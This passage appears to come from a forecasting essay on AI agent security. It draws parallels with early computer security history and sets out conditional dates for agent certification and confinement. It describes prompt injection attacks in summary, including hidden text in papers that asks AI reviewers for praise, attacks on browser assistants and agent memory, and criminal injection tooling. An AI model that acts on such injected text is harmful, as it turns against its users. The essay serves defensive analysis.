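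Software updates are a clearer advantage, at least for agents that run on the provider's computers, as Microsoft's Copilot does. Agents on a customer's machine, and the extensions that other companies write for them, depend on somebody installing the update. Healey (2026) reports in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that organizations take 243 days on average to patch a vulnerability.

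Attackers have also become faster. Healey writes that the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen from about ten months five years ago to three hours now. In one test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned known vulnerabilities into eight different working attacks within a few hours, for well under $20,000. On 3 December 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

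AI labour helps both attackers and defenders, but not equally at every point. Defenders make a lasting gain when they use it to prove that a monitor's code is correct, because the proof stays valid however clever attackers become, as long as its assumptions hold. A model's trained resistance to injection has no such guarantee, and a better attacking program can quickly undo it. So the more of an agent's security its builders move into ordinary code, the more they benefit from cheap AI labour.

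Extra labour can't shorten every delay. It has not yet given language models a reliable way to separate instructions from data. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at a security conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of the architecture. The next month, four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets ranged from a browser assistant to an agent's stored memory, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

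On balance, these differences should make the technical stages faster than they were for shared computers, but they should help much less with the institutional stages. Most of the 15 months between the first public draft of the Orange Book and the final version went on working through comments from industry and government. AI could summarise such comments, but people would still have to agree.

### Is this 1972 or 1995?

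Time-sharing may be the wrong precedent. *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, a 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, proposes a later one. Windows 95 had to run older programs, which assumed that any program could do anything to any file. Microsoft could not close off that access without breaking thousands of applications, so it and the antivirus companies blocked one technique at a time, and virus writers found others. When antivirus programs began to look for files that had grown, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused gaps inside files.

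Microsoft never fixed Windows 95. It built a separate system, Windows NT, and spent years moving its customers and their applications to it. The move ended only when Windows XP became the usual choice in the 2000s.

Agent security strongly resembles early computer security in one respect. Li and colleagues point out that agent products treat the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system assumes that a running program may be hostile. Developers are now writing tools and extensions for agents that have their user's full authority, and every extension that depends on this authority will make it harder to take away. If the comparison holds, delay is already making agents harder to secure, while the conventions for building them are still forming.

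The comparison with Windows is imperfect, according to the essay, because secure operating systems were "already a mature science" in 1995 and the remaining work was migration. For AI, the essay argues, nobody knows how to build a secure design even in principle, because the published techniques either restrict agents severely or merely make attacks more laborious. The Windows delay of six years or more was therefore the time needed to spread an existing design, with no research included. Counting the same interval from 2025 leads to 2031 or later, and for agents the research would have to be finished as well.

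This contrast is real but slightly overstated. Windows users eventually received the ordinary part of the science, such as separating programs from one another and controlling access to files. Systems that could handle secrets at several classification levels were still awkward in 1995, as the Navy's experiment with military email had shown. Agent security has a similar divide. Engineers know how to run an agent in a restricted environment, give it its own identity and limit where it can send data, but they don't know how to keep it safe while letting it act freely on a stranger's text. The Windows comparison fits the known controls fairly well, but no part of the old history fits the problem of acting on a stranger's text.

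The essay puts 10 to 15 years between the first personal computers and serious trouble from viruses. Its author expected the delay for agents to be shorter. At the time of writing, no real prompt injection attacks on agents were known, apart from hidden text in some research papers that asked AI reviewers for praise. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection by August 2026. That is about three years after agents with tools came into use.

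Healey prefers to compare the near future with the years from 1999 to 2004, when self-copying programs called worms repeatedly disabled large parts of the internet. In January 2003 one worm, SQL Slammer, scanned more than 90 per cent of the internet in less than ten minutes. The investment bank where Healey worked disconnected from the internet for a week. Worms spread so quickly because most computers had the same vulnerabilities. The best estimate Healey found for losses over those years is more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars.

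The losses led companies and policymakers to press Microsoft, which took 8,500 employees off new Windows features for two months while its security engineers retrained them. The Orange Book never had such an effect. Healey writes about software in general, but agents have the same weakness to a high degree because many of them run on a few models and some injections work on several of those models.

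Project Vail's *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies* finds that personal computers, email, websites, messaging and search each began with hardly any protection, became popular, attracted attacks and then gained defenses. Early email travelled as plain text, and anyone could send a message under any name. Encryption, checks on the sender and spam filters came later, because email would otherwise have become unusable. Early websites accepted passwords in plain text, but browsers now warn people about unencrypted pages.

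The pattern is weak evidence that agents will follow it. All the examples are technologies that survived, so they can't show how often protection fails to arrive. The essay also gives no dates for any of them. Its more useful point is that mass attacks triggered protection for the public, while the Pentagon's attempts to create it in advance mostly failed. A forecaster who accepts this should count the time to routine protection from the first large wave of attacks on agents, not from the dates of research papers.

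### Estimates with conditions attached

The estimates in the table are based on delays in early computer security whose causes seem likely to recur. Each estimate is a judgement and depends on a condition that may not be met.

| Milestone | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Graded criteria | a government body starts drafting graded requirements during 2027 | late 2029 to late 2031 |
| High-grade certificate | the criteria grade the runtime separately from the model, and some government insists on the grade | one to three years after the criteria |
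| Routine confinement of agents | a large wave of attacks begins in 2027 | 2030 to 2032 |
| General assistants that resist injected text reliably | a way to separate instructions from data | no date |

**Graded criteria.** The first Orange Book came two years and seven months after the evaluation centre opened, and almost four years after MITRE's draft scale. The range in the table adds those intervals to a start in 2027, which has not happened yet. In November 2026, NIST published a draft vocabulary with a new index of attacks on agents, which it describes as an aid to finding and citing them (NIST, 2026). MITRE's 1979 paper was further along because it already set out levels.

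The clearest reason to bring the estimate forward would be a draft with classes that a product could fail. If NIST publishes its final vocabulary and then nothing more by the end of 2027, the estimate should move later by at least as long as NIST goes without publishing. Private grades could come sooner, because AIUC could divide its certificate into levels within a year, and evidence from running agents could support them. *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft, AMD, Intel and two other organizations developed the TRACE standard for such evidence and handed it to the Linux Foundation. But a certificate becomes credible only through repeated scrutiny, and *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* places AIUC-1 at the start of that process.

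SCOMP received its high-grade certificate less than two years after the final criteria were issued, helped by Honeywell's early application. An AI agent could be certified as quickly if its maker chose a narrow job, such as moving figures from invoices into a fixed form, and submitted the product while the criteria were still in draft. The agent would not have to be proven flawless to earn a high grade. Padilla and Benzel reported that every implementation flaw found in testing SCOMP had been corrected, but they did not guarantee that no others remained.

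The first government contract that excludes ungraded agents would make this estimate firmer, as would a published proof covering the monitor in an agent that people can buy. A rule that every new model needs a complete re-evaluation would delay the date, possibly forever. If the criteria required a proof about the model's own behaviour, no product could meet them, and the class would probably have to be dropped, as the Orange Book dropped A2.

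**Routine confinement** means that an ordinary customer's agent runs by default in a restricted environment, under its own identity and with limited network access. Three years passed between the first great worm, in 1999, and the 2002 memo in which Bill Gates told Microsoft to put security ahead of new features. The worm years ended about two years after the memo. Similar intervals counted from 2027 give a range of 2030 to 2032. Vendors could move faster, since many already offer such restrictions and can change a default in an update. Without a wave of attacks they may be slower, because restrictions make agents less useful and customers have so far accepted the risk.

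Readers can test this estimate by installing the most popular agents with their default settings and checking whether a script the agent writes can read the user's private files and send them to a stranger. The estimate is too late if the leading products all prevent this by the end of 2027, and too early if vendors add restrictions to prevent it but most customers switch them off.

**Resistance to injected text.** An assistant that reads any email and acts freely on it needs more than confinement. No interval from the old history applies to it, because operating systems never had to solve this problem. Test scores will keep improving, but a low attack success rate can reflect a weak attacker. Better evidence would be a general assistant whose rate stayed close to zero for a year while outsiders kept improving their attacks. A model whose design kept instructions separate from data, but which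 could still follow a tool's documentation, would justify putting a date in the table.
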